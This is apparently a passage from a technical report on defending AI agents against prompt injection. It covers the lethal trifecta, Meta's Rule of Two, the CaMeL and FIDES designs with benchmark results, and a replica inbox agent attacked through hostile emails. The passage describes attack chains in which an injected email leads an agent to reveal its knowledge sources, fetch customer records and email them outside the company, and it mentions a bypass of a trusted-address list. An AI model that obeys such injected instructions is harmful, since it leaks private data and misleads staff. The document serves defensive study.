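*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers makers a short test of whether an agent has enough limits. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Capsule's and Zenity's descriptions of exploitable agents are versions of the same list.

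Willison recommends removing one of the three, and he considers the outbound route generally the easiest to remove. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing that route. But he warns that no vendor can do this for people who combine tools themselves. Makers on low-code platforms combine tools in this way.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

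- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, so it covers Tenable's $0 trip and the attack on Einstein. Willison's test would miss both because neither attack had to send data out.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and requires, at a minimum, "human-in-the-loop approval or another reliable means of validation". Its example is an assistant that manages someone's email. The developer can satisfy the rule by letting the assistant process only mail from trusted senders or by giving it no sensitive data. Otherwise, the assistant may send new messages only to a fixed list of trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

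Meta doesn't define "another reliable means". It hopes that a second AI system could eventually supervise the first. But the rule exists because AI systems can't yet detect injections reliably, so a supervising model would hardly qualify today. Meta also admits that the rule fits badly where approval is disruptive or ineffective, as in a background process. This limitation applies to an inbox agent, which runs in the background.

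Neither Willison nor Meta reports an experiment. They argue that the theft needs every link in a chain, so removing one link is enough to stop it. The argument is sound, but a company has to be sure it has actually removed the link. Salesforce thought its list of trusted addresses had closed the outbound route until SalesBleed bypassed it.

### Designs that fix the plan before reading the email

An agent that needs all three properties can still be safe if hostile text can't determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger an action with harmful effects.

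| Pattern | How it works | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests outside the list fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before it reads outside data | Hostile text can still change what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can falsify its own answer |
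| Dual LLM | A planning model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools | The second model can return false information |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes the whole task as a program | Hostile text can still change the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The message still influences the first action |

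For the retailer's chatbot, the paper suggests the action selector and context minimisation, since the person typing may be the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops the fifth pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on it, explains the steps:

1. A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
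2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planning model can't read.
4. Each value carries a record of its source and of who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or denies the call.

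The fourth step is necessary because a fixed plan can be unsafe if it leaves details to be filled in later. If the plan is to send a summary to whatever address the email gives, an attacker can supply the address without changing the plan.

These designs assume that a trusted user starts the task. Kolluri and colleagues say that attacks in the user's own prompt are outside the scope of such defences. An inbox agent has no user, so if the platform gave the planning model the stranger's email as the request, the design would offer no protection. The maker's instructions have to take the user's place. The planning model could use them to write a program for the replica that extracts the company's name from the email, looks up its representative, fetches its record and sends the representative a summary. A hostile email could still produce a wrong name or a misleading summary, but it couldn't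 add a step or a recipient.

This works because routing a request takes the same steps each time. But an agent that has to choose between a refund, a cancellation and a new booking must let the customer's email influence the plan. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) says the main limitation of such designs is that they can't express tasks whose steps have to depend on untrusted data.

### Labels on data

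Microsoft's researchers found a partial way around that restriction with FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues describe. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and attaches the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and its permitted readers are those who could read both:

R(*xy*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

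If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one record, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES then applies two policies to tool calls. The first allows a call with real consequences only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The second allows a message to go out only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. In the replica, the permitted readers of a Salesforce record would be employees, so the second policy would block an email to an outsider even if the model followed the injected instructions.

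The second policy wouldn't prevent discovery, because FIDES treats the agent's own configuration as public. The first policy would, because a stranger's email is untrusted and so couldn't lead to an outgoing message.

When a task depends on an email, FIDES lets the second model answer by choosing from a short fixed list, such as "invoice", "renewal" or "complaint". The company can let the planning model see that answer because one item from a fixed list leaves almost no room for an instruction.

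Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that they had been misjudged.

The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the policies were designed to forbid the benchmark's attacks and the researchers labelled every field those attacks used as untrusted. A company would have to label its fields correctly without knowing where the next attack will come from.

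The checks also prevented the agents from completing many honest tasks. The table gives the share they completed when nobody was attacking.

| Simulated environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

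Some of these failures happened because the system worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is hard to distinguish from prompt injection. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, think this comparison is unfair to FIDES. An unprotected agent that handles anything important normally has to ask a person before it acts, and the usual figures ignore those requests. They instead counted the tasks an agent could finish safely without approval. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without approval. FIDES finished 50.1%, and their successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, finished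 59.1%.

PRUDENTIA does better because its planning model receives the policies and can plan around them. It can also ask a person to vouch for a whole email once, whereas a simpler system would ask for approval of each of the ten actions the email requires. On completed tasks, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark, and FIDES needed 18.8. This reduction is a good answer to Naor Paz's complaint about humans clicking through an agent's actions, since a person sees only those the software can't clear. But the study assumed that this person would stop every harmful action, which real approvers won't do.

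CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, adds a way to verify plans before they run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. In such systems, text planted in a database can reach one agent through another, much as it did in AppOmni's test of ServiceNow.

From Models to Services says that developers can build these designs on top of commercial models. But a low-code maker doesn't write the planner. Copilot Studio's orchestrator plans from the event that started the run, which for an inbox agent is the stranger's email. Microsoft's guide to external threat detection covers filters and tool-call checks but doesn't mention labels of this kind, although Microsoft researchers published the code for FIDES. A maker can get part of the effect from an agent flow, which is safer but much less like an agent because the steps are fixed and a model only extracts the company's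 name and writes the summary.

### The replica with a fixed recipient

Suppose the replica's email tool accepts only the staff addresses in the account-owners file, and ordinary software checks the To, CC and BCC fields. The buyer with the wrong invoice notices no difference, because her complaint still goes to her representative.

Now when Zenity's first email arrives, the model follows its instructions and tries to send the names of its knowledge sources to an outside address, but the software rejects the call. The attacker receives no reply, so doesn't learn the file's name or even that an agent handles the inbox. If the attacker guesses these details and asks for customer records straight away, the agent may well fetch fifty of them, but it can't email them outside the company.

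The attacker could still use the injection to make the agent send a representative a false instruction, and the message would look as trustworthy as the agent's other mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker might similarly have an email assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action. The agent should also send only plain text, to prevent an image-based leak like the one in Copilot Cowork.

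An agent that has to answer customers can't use this control, so its protection has to come mainly from the limit on records. The table shows what each control would do if the company added it alone to the replica as Zenity built it. Exfiltration here means theft by email.

| Control | Injection | Discovery | Extraction | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks wordings it recognises | May miss a harmless-looking question | Helps only if it blocks the email | Helps only if it blocks the email |
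| Check on each tool call | No effect | May block the reply | May block the lookup | May block the email |
| Trigger limited to known senders | Stops strangers, but not a hijacked customer account | Same | Same | Same |
| Records limited to the sender's account | No effect | No effect | Limits it to one account | Limits it to one account |
| Cap on records per run and per day | No effect | No effect | Slows it | Slows it |
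| Recipients limited to staff | No effect | Stops the reply to the attacker | No effect | Stops it |
| Plan fixed from the maker's instructions, as in CaMeL | Can still distort names and summaries | Stops it | Limits it to the planned lookup | Stops it if the recipient comes from the company's file |
| Labels and both policies, as in FIDES | Can still distort text | Stops the reply to the attacker | May allow the lookup | Stops it if the labels are right |
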